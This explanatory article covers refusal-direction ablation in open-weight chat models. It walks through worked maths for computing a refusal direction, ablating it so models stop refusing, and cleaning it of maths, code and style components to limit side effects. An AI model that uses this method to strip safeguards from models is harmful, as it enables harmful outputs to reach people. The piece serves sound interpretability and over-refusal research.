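# Surgical refusal ablation: can refusal be separated from syntax, maths, code and reasoning in language models?

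## What is a refusal direction, and what happens when it is removed?

Developers train chat models to answer ordinary requests and refuse harmful ones, such as a request for a blackmail letter. Several companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produced, and anyone who downloads them can observe and alter the model's internal activity as it processes a prompt. In 2024, researchers reported that refusal in many of these models depends on one direction in that activity. Removing the direction largely stopped the models from refusing, and adding it made them refuse harmless requests too.

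Surgical refusal ablation is a later refinement of that experiment. Cristofano (2026), in *Surgical Refusal Ablation*, argues that the refusal direction, as usually estimated, also carries syntax, maths, code and reasoning, and that these parts can be subtracted to leave only refusal. This matters for the safety of open models because someone could then remove refusals without making the model less capable. It also matters to developers who want to reduce over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, give the example of a user asking how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program.

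### Activations and directions

A language model reads text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. For every token, a transformer (the design behind most current chat models) keeps a running list of numbers, typically several thousand long. The list begins as a code for the token itself. Each layer of the model then reads the list, computes something from it and from the lists of earlier tokens, and adds the result:

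new x = x + (what the layer computed from x and its context)

This running vector is the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one token is an activation. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into a probability for every possible next token.

An activation is therefore a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and many researchers suppose that models store concepts as directions in that space. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) link the idea's popularity to a 2013 finding that, in word vectors, the step from "king" to "queen" was roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman". In the strong version of the hypothesis, networks represent every feature they use as a direction. Clear counterexamples include the days of the week, which language models arrange in a circle. The weak version, that some features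 are directions, is hard to refute and therefore less informative.

Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of this kind only makes sense for a specific model, location in the model, dataset and definition of the feature. For example, they discuss a model trained on records of the board game Othello. A linear classifier applied to the model's activations could tell black stones from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy, but it reached 99% when the researchers redefined the task as telling "my" stones from "your" stones. Similarly, the answer for refusal may depend on which prompts a researcher uses and which kinds of declining they count.

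To compare two directions, researchers use cosine similarity. They multiply the two vectors number by number, add up the products and divide by the two lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 24/25, or 0.96; for (3, 4) and (−4, 3) it is 0. For random directions in a high-dimensional space, it is nearly always close to 0. With 4,096 dimensions it typically deviates from 0 by about 0.016, so even a cosine of 0.2 between two features is a sizeable overlap. This is only a rough guide, because real activations do not spread evenly over the space. If two features are exactly at right angles, one can change the first without changing the second. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), features are rarely exactly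 at right angles in practice.

### From two averages to one vector

The usual way to look for a refusal direction starts from a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones. The researcher runs the model on both, records the activations at the same place each time, averages each set and subtracts:

r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

This is called the difference of means, and it produces the raw refusal vector. Averaging evens out most of the variation between prompts within each set, and subtracting cancels whatever the two sets have in common. The resulting vector contains all the average differences between the sets, whether or not they relate to refusal.

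Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and the average activation was (4, 5) for harmful prompts and (1, 1) for harmless ones. Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives the raw refusal vector, (3, 4). Dividing this vector by its length, 5, gives the unit vector (0.6, 0.8), which has the same direction but a length of 1.

Directional ablation removes from an activation its component along that direction. With r now standing for the unit vector, the formula is

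x' = x − r(r · x)

The product r · x measures how far the activation x extends along r, and the formula subtracts that much of r from x. For the harmful average, the product is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.4, so the activation becomes (4, 5) − 6.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.16, −0.12). For the harmless average, the product is 1.4, so the activation becomes (1, 1) − 1.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.16, −0.12). The two averages are now the same, so the model can no longer use the difference between them at that point in the model.

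The same arithmetic shows how removing r could cause side effects. If the harmful prompts also differed from the harmless ones in grammar, for example, removing r also erases that average difference. Any feature loses the part of it that lies along r, so only features at right angles to r are unchanged.

### The experiments of 2024

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, carried out this operation on 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families, ranging from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed many candidate vectors, discarded those that changed its behaviour on harmless prompts too much, and kept the one that best suppressed refusal. The small side effects they reported are therefore partly a result of how they chose the vector.

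The first causal test was to remove the direction. The unedited models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public test set. Ablating the direction sharply reduced refusal rates. In Llama-3 8B, the share of answers containing a stock refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry" fell from 95% to 1%, and the share that a separate classifier labelled safe fell from 97% to 15%. The second figure is more informative because an answer can avoid these phrases and still contain nothing harmful. For example, one edited model, told to prove that the Earth is flat, explained that it is round.

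In the second test, Arditi and colleagues added the raw refusal vector to the models' activations while the models processed 100 harmless instructions, and the models began to refuse them. Gemma 7B had listed the physical benefits of yoga without the vector, but with it added, the model refused and wrote that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". They concluded from the two tests that the direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal.

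This is strong evidence about behaviour, but the edit did not suppress refusal equally in every model. On HarmBench, another test set, the edited Qwen 72B gave harmful answers to 78.0% of the 159 requests, while the edited Llama-2 70B, running with its default system prompt, did so for only 4.4%. Other work has also challenged the claim of a single direction. For example, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) describes geometrically distinct directions for different categories of refusal.

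The direction's meaning is even less certain. Arditi and colleagues say it might represent "harm" or "danger", or nothing that has a simple name. One of their experiments makes the "harm" or "danger" reading plausible. In four base models, which had not yet been trained to behave as assistants, harmful prompts already produced activations with a high cosine similarity to the refusal direction, even though base models do not refuse. Safety training therefore seems to repurpose a representation that already existed.

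### What the edited models could still do

Anyone with a model's weights can make the change permanent. Arditi and colleagues tested permanently edited models on six standard benchmarks. The table gives scores before and after the edit on three of them: MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam in school and university subjects; GSM8K, which consists of grade-school maths word problems; and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

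| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.8B | 43.1 → 43.0 | 30.0 → 29.7 | 41.7 → 37.1 |
| Qwen 7B | 56.8 → 54.8 | 48.1 → 41.8 | 51.6 → 47.9 |
| Qwen 14B | 65.9 → 66.1 | 60.3 → 59.3 | 52.9 → 50.4 |
| Qwen 72B | 77.2 → 76.5 | 75.5 → 76.3 | 56.4 → 55.0 |
| Yi 6B | 63.2 → 62.6 | 40.6 → 39.0 | 50.1 → 44.2 |
| Yi 34B | 74.9 → 73.5 | 65.0 → 65.5 | 55.4 → 51.9 |
| Gemma 2B | 36.9 → 36.8 | 11.1 → 10.8 | 45.8 → 40.4 |
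| Gemma 7B | 51.7 → 51.8 | 32.0 → 31.3 | 47.1 → 44.7 |
| Llama-2 7B | 47.5 → 46.8 | 23.1 → 22.7 | 45.3 → 41.6 |
| Llama-2 13B | 53.6 → 53.6 | 35.6 → 35.3 | 44.0 → 42.6 |
| Llama-2 70B | 63.0 → 63.1 | 53.0 → 54.5 | 52.8 → 51.8 |
| Llama-3 8B | 65.8 → 65.0 | 75.9 → 74.3 | 51.7 → 48.3 |
| Llama-3 70B | 79.9 → 79.8 | 91.2 → 90.8 | 61.8 → 59.5 |

TruthfulQA scores fell in all 13 models, by between 1.0 and 5.9 points. Arditi and colleagues point out that its questions touch on conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the topics models refuse to discuss. In their example, a question asks why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships. The original Llama-3 8B corrected the premise, whereas the edited model speculated about the government's motives. The score does not distinguish between a loss of truthfulness and a loss of the habit of pushing back.

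On the other five benchmarks, the average loss was below one point, and most changes were too small to distinguish from noise. The clearest exception is Qwen 7B, which lost 2.0 points on MMLU and 6.3 on GSM8K, about an eighth of its original GSM8K score. Both falls were statistically significant. Yi 34B's scores fell on MMLU and on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reading. GSM8K scores fell in ten of the 13 models, though by less than a point in six of them. GSM8K is the only maths test among the six benchmarks, and none of the six involves writing code. The results therefore support the claim that ablation left general knowledge largely intact in these models, but they provide little evidence about harder maths or programming.

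### Perplexity and two kinds of divergence

Benchmarks can miss some effects of an edit, because a model can still output the correct answer after its probability falls. Researchers therefore also compare the model's output probabilities before and after the edit.

**Perplexity** measures how badly a model predicts a given text. It is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to each actual next token. If the model gives the four tokens of a short text the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, their product is 1/256, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely options. Arditi and colleagues report the loss, which is the natural logarithm of perplexity. On a sample of web text, ablation raised the loss of Llama-3 8B from 2.348 to 2.362, or a perplexity of about 10.5 to 10.6.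 Across the 13 models, this loss rose in seven and fell in six, so ablation had no consistent effect on how well they predicted web text.

**First-token KL divergence** compares the probabilities that the original and edited models give to the first token of an answer. It is the sum, over all possible tokens, of the edited model's probability times the natural logarithm of that probability divided by the original model's. If the original model gives "Sure" and "I" probabilities of 0.5 each, and the edited model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. Identical models score 0. Swapping the two models in the formula changes the result in this example to 0.51. Cristofano puts the edited model first, as here, and averages over many passages of text.

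First-token KL divergence is popular and takes little compute, but it compares the original and edited models only on the first token of their answers. An edited model can begin its answer exactly as before and still make an error in the third line of a calculation, which this measure would miss. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, compared methods for removing refusal and found that a low first-token KL divergence did not guarantee a small loss of capability.

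**Teacher-forced divergence** covers the whole answer. Under teacher forcing, the model receives a fixed answer and, at each position, assigns a probability to the answer's next token, even if it would have written a different one. Young scores the original model's answers to harmless prompts with both the original and edited models, then averages the gap between their log-probabilities over the tokens. If the original model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5, and the edited model gives them 0.8, 0.45 and 0.5, only the second token differs. Its gap is ln 2, or 0.69, so the divergence is 0.69/3, or 0.23. The first token's probability is unchanged, so the first-token measure could be zero.

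Arditi and colleagues had in effect made this measurement in 2024, when they computed each model's loss on its own answers before and after ablation. The loss rose in all 13 models, by amounts from 0.003 in Llama-2 70B to 0.068 in Yi 34B. An increase of 0.068 means that the edited model gave each token of the original's answers about 7% less probability on average. Some increase is unsurprising, because the answers were made up of the original model's most likely tokens, and almost any edit would lower their probability. Subtracting the whole raw refusal vector from every token's activation at a single layer, an alternative to ablation, raised the loss far more, by 0.246 in Llama-3 8B compared with 0.018 for ablation.

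Teacher forcing can still make an edited model look better than it is, because the model is always given the correct answer so far, so one mistake cannot lead to the next. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), which examines methods for changing the facts a model has stored, reports that every method scored worse when the models had to continue from their own output. An edited model can therefore have low perplexity on maths text and still make more errors when it solves a problem from start to finish.

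### The dispute over side effects

Arditi and colleagues described the effect on other capabilities as minimal, but warned that their findings might not extend to larger or later models. Later results are mixed. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026), MMLU scores fell by at most 2.1 points in six newer models. But in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) found that models that write out a chain of thought before answering typically lost 5–30% of their original score on hard reasoning tests.

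Cristofano also reports damage, and attributes it to the raw refusal vector being polysemantic, meaning that it carries several meanings at once. On this account, ablating the vector also removes parts of maths, coding and grammar that happened to occur with harmful prompts. The damage would then come from an estimation error that a cleaner vector could avoid. Alternatively, the models themselves may use some of the same directions for refusing and for reasoning, in which case subtracting the shared part from the vector would also subtract some of the refusal.

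## Why does a difference of means contain more than refusal?

Harmful and harmless prompts differ in whether the model refuses them, but they usually also differ in subject, vocabulary, sentence form and how harmful they appear to the model. The raw refusal vector contains all of these differences.

### The raw vector as a sum

Suppose a researcher collects the two sets without checking how many prompts ask for computer code, and 30% of the harmful prompts and 10% of the harmless ones happen to do so. Suppose also that a request for code adds a vector c to the activation, and that an upcoming refusal adds a vector s. If the model refuses all the harmful prompts and none of the harmless ones, the averages are

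mean(harmful) = m + s + 0.3c

mean(harmless) = m + 0.1c

where m stands for everything the two sets share. Subtracting gives s + 0.2c. The shared part has gone, but a fifth of the code vector remains.

Cristofano writes the general case as

r = s + sum of a_k·c_k

where r is the raw refusal vector and s is the part of it due to refusal. Each c_k is the direction of some other feature, such as code, maths or negation. The coefficient a_k is the amount by which the harmful prompts exceed the harmless ones in that feature, on average. The example above has one such feature, with a coefficient of 0.2.

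A coefficient can also be negative. If the harmless set contains many arithmetic problems and the harmful set contains none, the coefficient for maths in r is negative. Ablation would still affect maths, because it removes an activation's component along r whether that component is positive or negative.

A slight imbalance can matter a lot if the feature is strong. If s is (1, 0) and c is (0, 5), then r is (1, 0) + 0.2 × (0, 5) = (1, 1). The cosine between r and s is only 0.71, and half of r's squared length comes from code.

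Cristofano presents the equation as a hypothesis. It assumes that the effects of different features add up, and it does not determine which part of r is refusal. The vector (1, 1) could be a mixture of refusal and code, or it could be refusal alone in a model that uses both numbers to represent it. To tell these apart, a researcher needs other evidence, such as an experiment that varies refusal and code separately.

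### Topic, vocabulary and sentence form

Researchers rarely match the harmful and harmless prompts by subject. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026), for example, compares 450 prompts from a public list of harmful requests with 450 from a general collection of instructions. In *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration*, Petrov (2026) found no published work that had controlled the subjects of the harmless prompts. If the harmful prompts are about hacking and the harmless ones are about cooking, the difference of means includes the difference between computing and cooking.

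A difference of means can contain many things, as a harmless example shows. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) subtracted the average activation on general answers from the average on answers to medical research questions. They then broke up the differences between individual activations with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each vector as a sum of a few components from a learned list. To name a component, they added it to the model's activations and had another language model describe how the answers changed.

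In Qwen2.5 7B, the "medical" difference contained separate components for cell signalling, treatments, diseases and framing a topic in terms of research studies. In Llama 3.1 8B, one component mainly made the model use the word "patients" more often. A vector that a researcher might label "medicine" therefore included several subjects, a writing style and the frequency of a single word.

Adding the whole medical vector also introduced different concepts into answers to different instructions. Hiramatsu and colleagues measured how similar these concepts were to one another. The average similarity was between 0.14 and 0.21 in their four tests, compared with 0.33 to 0.46 for the separate components. In each test, they had kept only the two to four components, out of 16, that had clear effects, and they report that this selection explains part of the gap.

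In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) deliberately planted an unwanted topic in training data to measure how much damage it can do. They took ten concepts from a public benchmark and built two training sets of equal size. One had a natural mix of topics, and in the other about 90% of the examples came from a single topic. They computed a vector for each concept by subtracting an overall average from the concept's average. The vectors from the set dominated by one topic had a cosine of 0.849 with the direction of that topic, so topic made up about 72% (0.849²) of their squared length.

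Steering with these vectors also worked much worse. The score, which measures from 0 to 2 how well the text expresses the concept, stays relevant to the instruction and reads fluently, fell from 0.565 to 0.306. When Xenos and colleagues removed the topic direction from the vectors, it rose to 0.583, which is good evidence that the topic had caused the loss. The imbalance was deliberately extreme, and the experiment added vectors rather than ablating them, so it does not show how much topic an ordinary refusal vector contains.

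Better prompts cannot balance every feature. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* points out that toxic text usually has negative sentiment, so harmful prompts will tend to be more negative than harmless ones. Some features also overlap in the model itself. In word vectors, for instance, "doctor" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "nurse", because the direction for gender overlaps with directions for professions.

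In the worst case, two features always occur together, so a difference of means contains both. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes models that had to decide whether one statement contradicts another or follows from it. When the statements contradicted each other, a model succeeded by answering "contradiction" and failed by answering "entailment". The difference between successes and failures was therefore also the difference between two labels, and the vector could capture a preference for a label instead of better reasoning. More data of the same kind would not have helped. Extracting the vector with principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variation, did not help either.

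Refusal vectors have the same problem, because models refuse nearly all the harmful prompts and answer nearly all the harmless ones. A difference of means between the two sets therefore cannot separate the model's representation of harmfulness from its representation of an upcoming refusal.

### Harmfulness and refusal

To separate harmfulness from refusal, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. For example, Llama-3 8B refused to explain the easiest way to "sever" one's employment with a company, or how to "strangle" options, which are a kind of financial contract.

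Zhao and colleagues recorded activations at two points in a chat model's input. The first was the last token of the user's instruction. A few fixed tokens follow the instruction to mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the assistant's, and the second point was the last of these. The model has processed the whole request by both points, so either activation could in principle represent both harmfulness and refusal.

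At each point, they averaged the activations for harmful prompts that the model had refused and, separately, for harmless prompts that it had accepted. They then checked which average was closer to each mismatched prompt, meaning a harmless prompt the model had refused or a harmful one it had accepted. At the end of the instruction, the refused harmless prompts were mostly closer to the harmless average, and the accepted harmful prompts were closer to the harmful average. At the end of the fixed tokens, prompts instead grouped by whether the model refused them. This happened in all three models they tested (Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen2 7B), although in Llama-2 the grouping by refusal appeared only in the later layers.

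They next computed a difference of means at each point, which gave a harmfulness direction from the end of the instruction and a refusal direction from the end of the fixed tokens. In Llama-2, their cosine similarity was only about 0.1. Adding either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama-3, the refusal rate reached 94% with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction, although the harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models. Refusal rates alone were therefore not enough to show that the two directions represented different things.

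For their causal test, Zhao and colleagues designed a task in which the two directions should have opposite effects. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, telling it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For a harmless request, the model should switch from "No" to "Certainly" if it comes to see the request as more harmful, but keep saying "No" if it only becomes more inclined to refuse.

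The results matched this prediction. Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". Subtracting the harmfulness direction from harmful requests produced "No", while subtracting the refusal direction did not change the model's judgment. However, subtracting the refusal direction from harmless requests tended to produce "Certainly". The refusal direction may therefore contain a superficial tendency to say no, which is close to the negation that Cristofano treats as a style feature.

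*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), a follow-up, gives partial support. It reports a cosine of 0.16 between the harmfulness and refusal directions, and extends the finding to models that reason before they answer. In a similar causal test, adding the harmfulness direction changed 33% of the answers from a 14B Qwen model and 23% of those from Llama 3.1 8B. The Llama result disappeared in a stricter test that compared the direction with a random one of the same length, so the causal claim rests on the Qwen model.

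These results suggest that the mixture in r depends on where in the input the researcher records the activations, as well as on the prompts. Researchers usually record the raw refusal vector at the end of the fixed tokens, where Zhao and colleagues found mainly refusal, but harmfulness is probably present there too. Arditi and colleagues found that harmful prompts already lined up with the refusal direction in base models, which do not refuse, and a vector that contained only refusal would not explain that. Zhao and colleagues describe their work as proof that harmfulness and refusal can be separated in 7B and 8B models, and say that models may also interleave them in other ways.

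### The offset that subtraction hides

Ablation can disturb harmless activations even if r contains only refusal. The difference of means cancels the shared part m, but ablation acts on the whole activation, and m may have a component along r. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, argue that researchers had assumed without justification that a value of zero along r means "no refusal". Typical activations are often far from zero, and a harmless prompt can have a substantial component along r.

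In the previous section's two-number example, ablation moved both the harmful average, (4, 5), and the harmless average, (1, 1), to (0.16, −0.12). So the harmless average also moved to a point that the model's activations may never normally reach.

Marshall and colleagues correct for this by adding back the component that the harmless average has along r:

x' = x − r(r · x) + r(r · mean(harmless))

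In the example, that component is 1.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.84, 1.12), and adding it to each result puts both averages at (1, 1), where the harmless average started. The formula is affine, meaning it has a constant term as well as terms that depend on x.

Marshall and colleagues tested the correction on ten models. It made the clearest difference in a version of RWKV, a non-transformer recurrent network that processes text through a running summary. After plain ablation, the model produced strings of digits and fragments of words, but after corrected ablation it wrote coherent text. Inspecting the activations, they found that plain ablation changed this model much more strongly than Llama 2.

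The RWKV result suggests that the offset could also explain the side effects that Cristofano attributes to a polysemantic vector, since both versions used the same r and differed only in the offset. Damage after ablation is therefore not enough to show that r contains maths or syntax. But this was an extreme failure in one unusual model, and plain ablation left most of the transformers that Arditi and colleagues tested largely intact.

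### Too few prompts

The sources of contamination described so far would remain even with unlimited prompts. Sampling error arises because a researcher averages over a limited number of them. Prompts vary in many ways, and in a small set some of this variation doesn't average out. If seven of 12 maths prompts happen to mention money, the "maths" direction will partly represent the topic of money.

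The typical length of this error is easy to estimate. If activations typically lie a distance d from the average of their set, and each set has n prompts, the error in the difference of means has a length of about

d × √(2/n)

Halving the error takes four times as many prompts. The table shows a made-up example where d is 20 and the true averages are 10 apart.

| Prompts in each set | Typical length of the error | Cosine between the estimated and true difference |
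|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8.2 | 0.77 |
| 112 | 2.7 | 0.97 |
| 450 | 1.3 | 0.99 |

Cristofano's refusal contrast uses about 112 harmful prompts, but each capability and style direction uses only about 10–15 prompts on each side. If real activations resembled the example, the refusal vector would be fairly accurate and the capability directions quite noisy. Independent noise also makes overlaps between directions look smaller than they are. With the figures in the table, a true cosine of 0.3 between refusal and maths would be measured as about 0.22 (0.3 × 0.97 × 0.77).

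Noise can also make unrelated directions appear to overlap. If a researcher subtracts the mean activation of the same small set of harmless prompts from the means for harmful prompts and maths prompts, the sampling error in the harmless mean enters both vectors. If the vectors contained only sampling error and all the sets were the same size, their expected cosine would be about 0.5. Cristofano avoids this problem by using separate prompts for the capability directions.

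### How large is a large cosine?

The size of an overlap should be judged against the cosine expected between unrelated vectors. For random directions spread evenly over 2,000 dimensions, that cosine typically has a size of 1/√2,000, or about 0.02. By that standard, Cristofano's overlaps with logic and coding in one 2B model are large, at around 0.2, or about ten times the typical size.

Real activations, however, vary a lot along some directions and very little along most others, and differences between averages tend to lie along the high-variation directions. If all the variation were spread evenly over 50 of the 2,000 dimensions, two unrelated differences would typically have a cosine of 1/√50, or about 0.14, so an overlap of 0.2 would be only slightly larger than expected by chance.

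The real chance level differs between models and between layers, so researchers have to measure it. They could, for example, compute vectors for many pairs of unrelated subjects, such as gardening and astronomy, using the same number of prompts as for the capability directions. The cosines between these vectors and the refusal vector would show how much overlap with refusal to expect from any pair of subjects. An overlap with maths would be notable only if it fell outside that range.

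Zhao and colleagues call the cosine of 0.1 between the harmfulness and refusal directions low because they compare it with cosines measured on new prompts. In Llama-2, the activations for these prompts had an average cosine with the refusal direction of 0.57 if the model refused the prompt and −0.14 if it accepted. This is more informative than comparing 0.1 with 0.02, but the comparison is indirect, because 0.1 is a cosine between two directions, while 0.57 and −0.14 are average cosines between a direction and whole activations. The two directions also come from different tokens, and a model might represent the same feature differently at each token.

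Even a small cosine can have a noticeable effect. Suppose the cosine between the refusal vector and a maths direction is 0.2, so only 4% of the refusal vector's squared length lies along the maths direction. If an activation extends 10 units along the refusal vector, ablation changes its value along the maths direction by 10 × 0.2 = 2 units. That is a large change if maths prompts normally differ from other prompts by only 1 unit along that direction. The side effects therefore depend on how far activations extend along the refusal vector as well as on the angle.

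### Matching the prompts by topic

The obvious remedy for topic contamination is to choose harmless prompts that resemble the harmful ones in everything except harm. When matched prompts are unavailable, researchers sometimes subtract the average of the whole dataset instead, as *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes. This cannot remove a confound, because it shortens the vector without changing its direction. If a share p of the dataset shows the behaviour, the result is the ordinary difference of means multiplied by 1 − p.

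Petrov tried proper matching on Qwen 3.5 2B. For each of nine categories of harmful request, he wrote harmless prompts on the same subject. For hacking, he wrote prompts about defending and administering computer networks. Vectors from unmatched prompts could eliminate refusal on his ten test prompts, but with the matched vectors, the model still refused at least nine of the ten in every test.

He thinks this happens because matching removes too much. The difference between matched sets was about a tenth as long as the difference between unmatched ones, and he argues that ablating it changed the activations by less than their normal variation. On his account, the topic component has no effect on refusal but makes the vector long enough for the edit to work.

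This explanation works only if the strength of the edit depends on the length of the vector. In the standard formula for ablation it does not, because the researcher first divides r by its length. A short difference could still be a problem, because the same amount of sampling noise distorts a short vector more. In the invented example above, with 50 prompts per set, the cosine between the estimated and true differences would be 0.93 if the true difference had length 10, but only 0.24 if it had length 1. But Petrov's measurements suggest that the matched vectors were not mostly noise. He compared the vectors with the differences between 18 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair were on the same topic, but the model refused one and answered the other. The average overlap was 60% for a version of the matched vectors and 69% for the unmatched ones. The lower overlap for the matched vectors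 also counts against his description of them as purer.

Alternatively, the component that matching removed may have contributed to the ablation's effect. A question about network security and a request for help with hacking share a subject, but the model may also represent both as sensitive, and matching would cancel that too. Zhao and colleagues showed that perceived harmfulness can itself trigger refusal, so removing a representation of dangerous subjects might suppress refusal further along in the model. In that case, part of the apparent topic contamination belongs to the refusal mechanism, and a vector without it would be less effective. Petrov did not ablate the topic component on its own, which would have helped to decide between the two explanations.

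An informal replication of the 2024 experiments conflicts with Petrov's result. Its author used a language model to write 1,000 pairs of prompts that were as similar as possible except in intent. In Qwen 1.8B, the vector from these matched prompts closely resembled the one from unmatched prompts and worked slightly better. Matched vectors also suppressed most refusals in three of the six other small models, including an 8B Llama. They had little effect in two smaller Llama models, which the author attributes to refusal using several directions in those models. Matching could also be the cause, because the author reports a comparison with unmatched prompts only for Qwen 1.8B.

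The two experiments give very different estimates of how much topic contaminates the difference of means. If matching makes the difference ten times shorter and the part it removes is at right angles to what remains, topic made up about 99% of the squared length of Petrov's unmatched vector. If the replication's matched and unmatched vectors had a cosine of about 0.95, as its author seems to report, topic made up only about 10%. The models may really differ this much. Qwen 3.5 2B uses a different attention mechanism from standard transformers in about three quarters of its layers. The methods also differed, since Petrov matched whole categories and extracted several vectors at once, whereas the replication matched individual prompts and used a simple difference of means.

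Petrov's result is weak evidence that matching fails in general, since it comes from one model and ten test prompts. The replication is no stronger evidence that matching works, because a language model assigned its scores. Neither author compared maths or coding performance after ablation with matched and unmatched vectors, which would most directly test whether contamination from the prompts damages those abilities. Cristofano calls his harmless set matched, without saying in what respect, and still found overlaps with logic and coding.

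## How is projecting out capability directions meant to isolate refusal?

Cristofano's method subtracts other features from the raw refusal vector after it has been computed, whereas matching the prompts tries to keep them out from the start. He estimates a direction for each ability he wants to protect, measures how far the refusal vector extends along it, and removes that part. The formula is the same as for directional ablation, but ablation applies it to the model's activations on every prompt, while this step applies it only to the refusal vector, before any ablation.

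### One capability direction

Let r be the raw refusal vector and c a capability direction of length 1. For maths, c could be the average activation on prompts that call for maths minus the average on prompts that do not, divided by its length. The cleaned refusal vector is

r_clean = r − c(c · r)

The product c · r measures the overlap, and the result is at right angles to c.

Suppose again that an activation has only two numbers, the first for refusal and the second for maths, and that the raw unit vector is (0.96, 0.28). Its cosine with the maths axis is 0.28. A prompt that involves maths and nothing else produces the activation (0, 10), which extends 2.8 units along the raw vector, so ablation gives

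(0, 10) − 2.8 × (0.96, 0.28) = (−2.69, 9.22)

The activation loses about 8% of its maths value. Its refusal value changes more and is now well below zero, even though the prompt had nothing to do with refusal.

To clean the vector, the researcher subtracts its maths part, (0, 0.28), which leaves (0.96, 0), or (1, 0) after scaling to length 1. Ablating (1, 0) leaves the maths activation (0, 10) unchanged. In this example it also removes refusal more completely. A pure refusal activation, (10, 0), becomes (0, 0), whereas ablating the raw vector would leave (0.78, −2.69).

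The example assumes that the researcher knows the true maths axis, but in practice c is an estimate and can be contaminated too. Suppose the estimated maths direction is (0.28, 0.96), so that it leans towards refusal as much as the refusal vector leans towards maths. The cleaned vector is then (0.96, −0.28). Cleaning has reversed the sign of its overlap with the true maths axis but has not made the overlap smaller. Cristofano computes his capability directions as differences of means from small sets of prompts, so anything that can contaminate a refusal vector can also contaminate them. For example, if the coding prompts mention passwords more often than the comparison prompts, the "coding" direction may include part of what the model uses to recognise harm.

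### Several directions at once

Capabilities overlap with one another, which makes it harder to remove several of them. Suppose an activation has three numbers, the maths direction is (0, 1, 0) and the code direction is (0, 0.6, 0.8), so their cosine is 0.6. Let the raw vector be (3, 1, 1), without scaling it to length 1. It extends 1 unit along maths and 1.4 units along code. Subtracting both amounts gives

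(3, 1, 1) − 1 × (0, 1, 0) − 1.4 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (3, −0.84, −0.12)

This removes what maths and code have in common twice, so the result has a negative overlap with both.

The researcher could instead subtract one direction and measure the overlap again before subtracting the next. Removing maths first gives (3, 0, 1), and removing code from that gives (3, −0.48, 0.36). The vector is now at right angles to code, but the second step has reintroduced an overlap of −0.48 with maths. Removing code first and then maths gives (3, 0, −0.12), so the result depends on the order.

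A joint regression avoids both problems. It finds the weighted sum of the capability directions that comes closest to the raw vector, then subtracts that sum from the vector. In this example, the weights are 0.25 for maths and 1.25 for code, so the sum is (0, 1, 1). Subtracting it leaves (3, 0, 0), which is at right angles to both directions.

Replacing the directions with perpendicular ones that span the same space before projecting them out gives the same result. *EmoRSS* (2026), which aims to reduce over-refusal caused by emotion in the prompt, makes the same kind of replacement for 32 learned components related to refusal. It then keeps the part of a vector inside their space, whereas Cristofano would keep the part outside.

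### The regression in surgical refusal ablation

Cristofano uses three groups of directions. The capability directions include logic, maths, coding and curiosity. The style directions include negative commands, sentiment and affirmative phrasing. The third group represents ideas close to refusal, such as privacy, deception and uncertainty about what is true. Only the first two groups enter the regression, so subtracting them can also remove part of the third. For example, if the direction for logic overlaps with the one for deception, subtracting logic also subtracts some deception.

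With the capability and style directions as the columns of a matrix A, and a list of weights w, the two steps are

ŵ = the w that minimises |r − Aw|² + λ|w|²

r_clean = r − Aŵ

The first term measures how much of the raw vector the weighted sum fails to reproduce. The second penalises large weights, which makes this a ridge regression. Subtracting the fitted sum from the raw vector is called residualisation. The residual is the cleaned refusal vector.

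The penalty is useful when two directions are nearly parallel. If the estimated directions for logic and maths have a cosine of 0.99, the small difference between them may be mostly sampling noise. An ordinary regression would remove any part of r along that difference, while a ridge regression would leave most of it in place.

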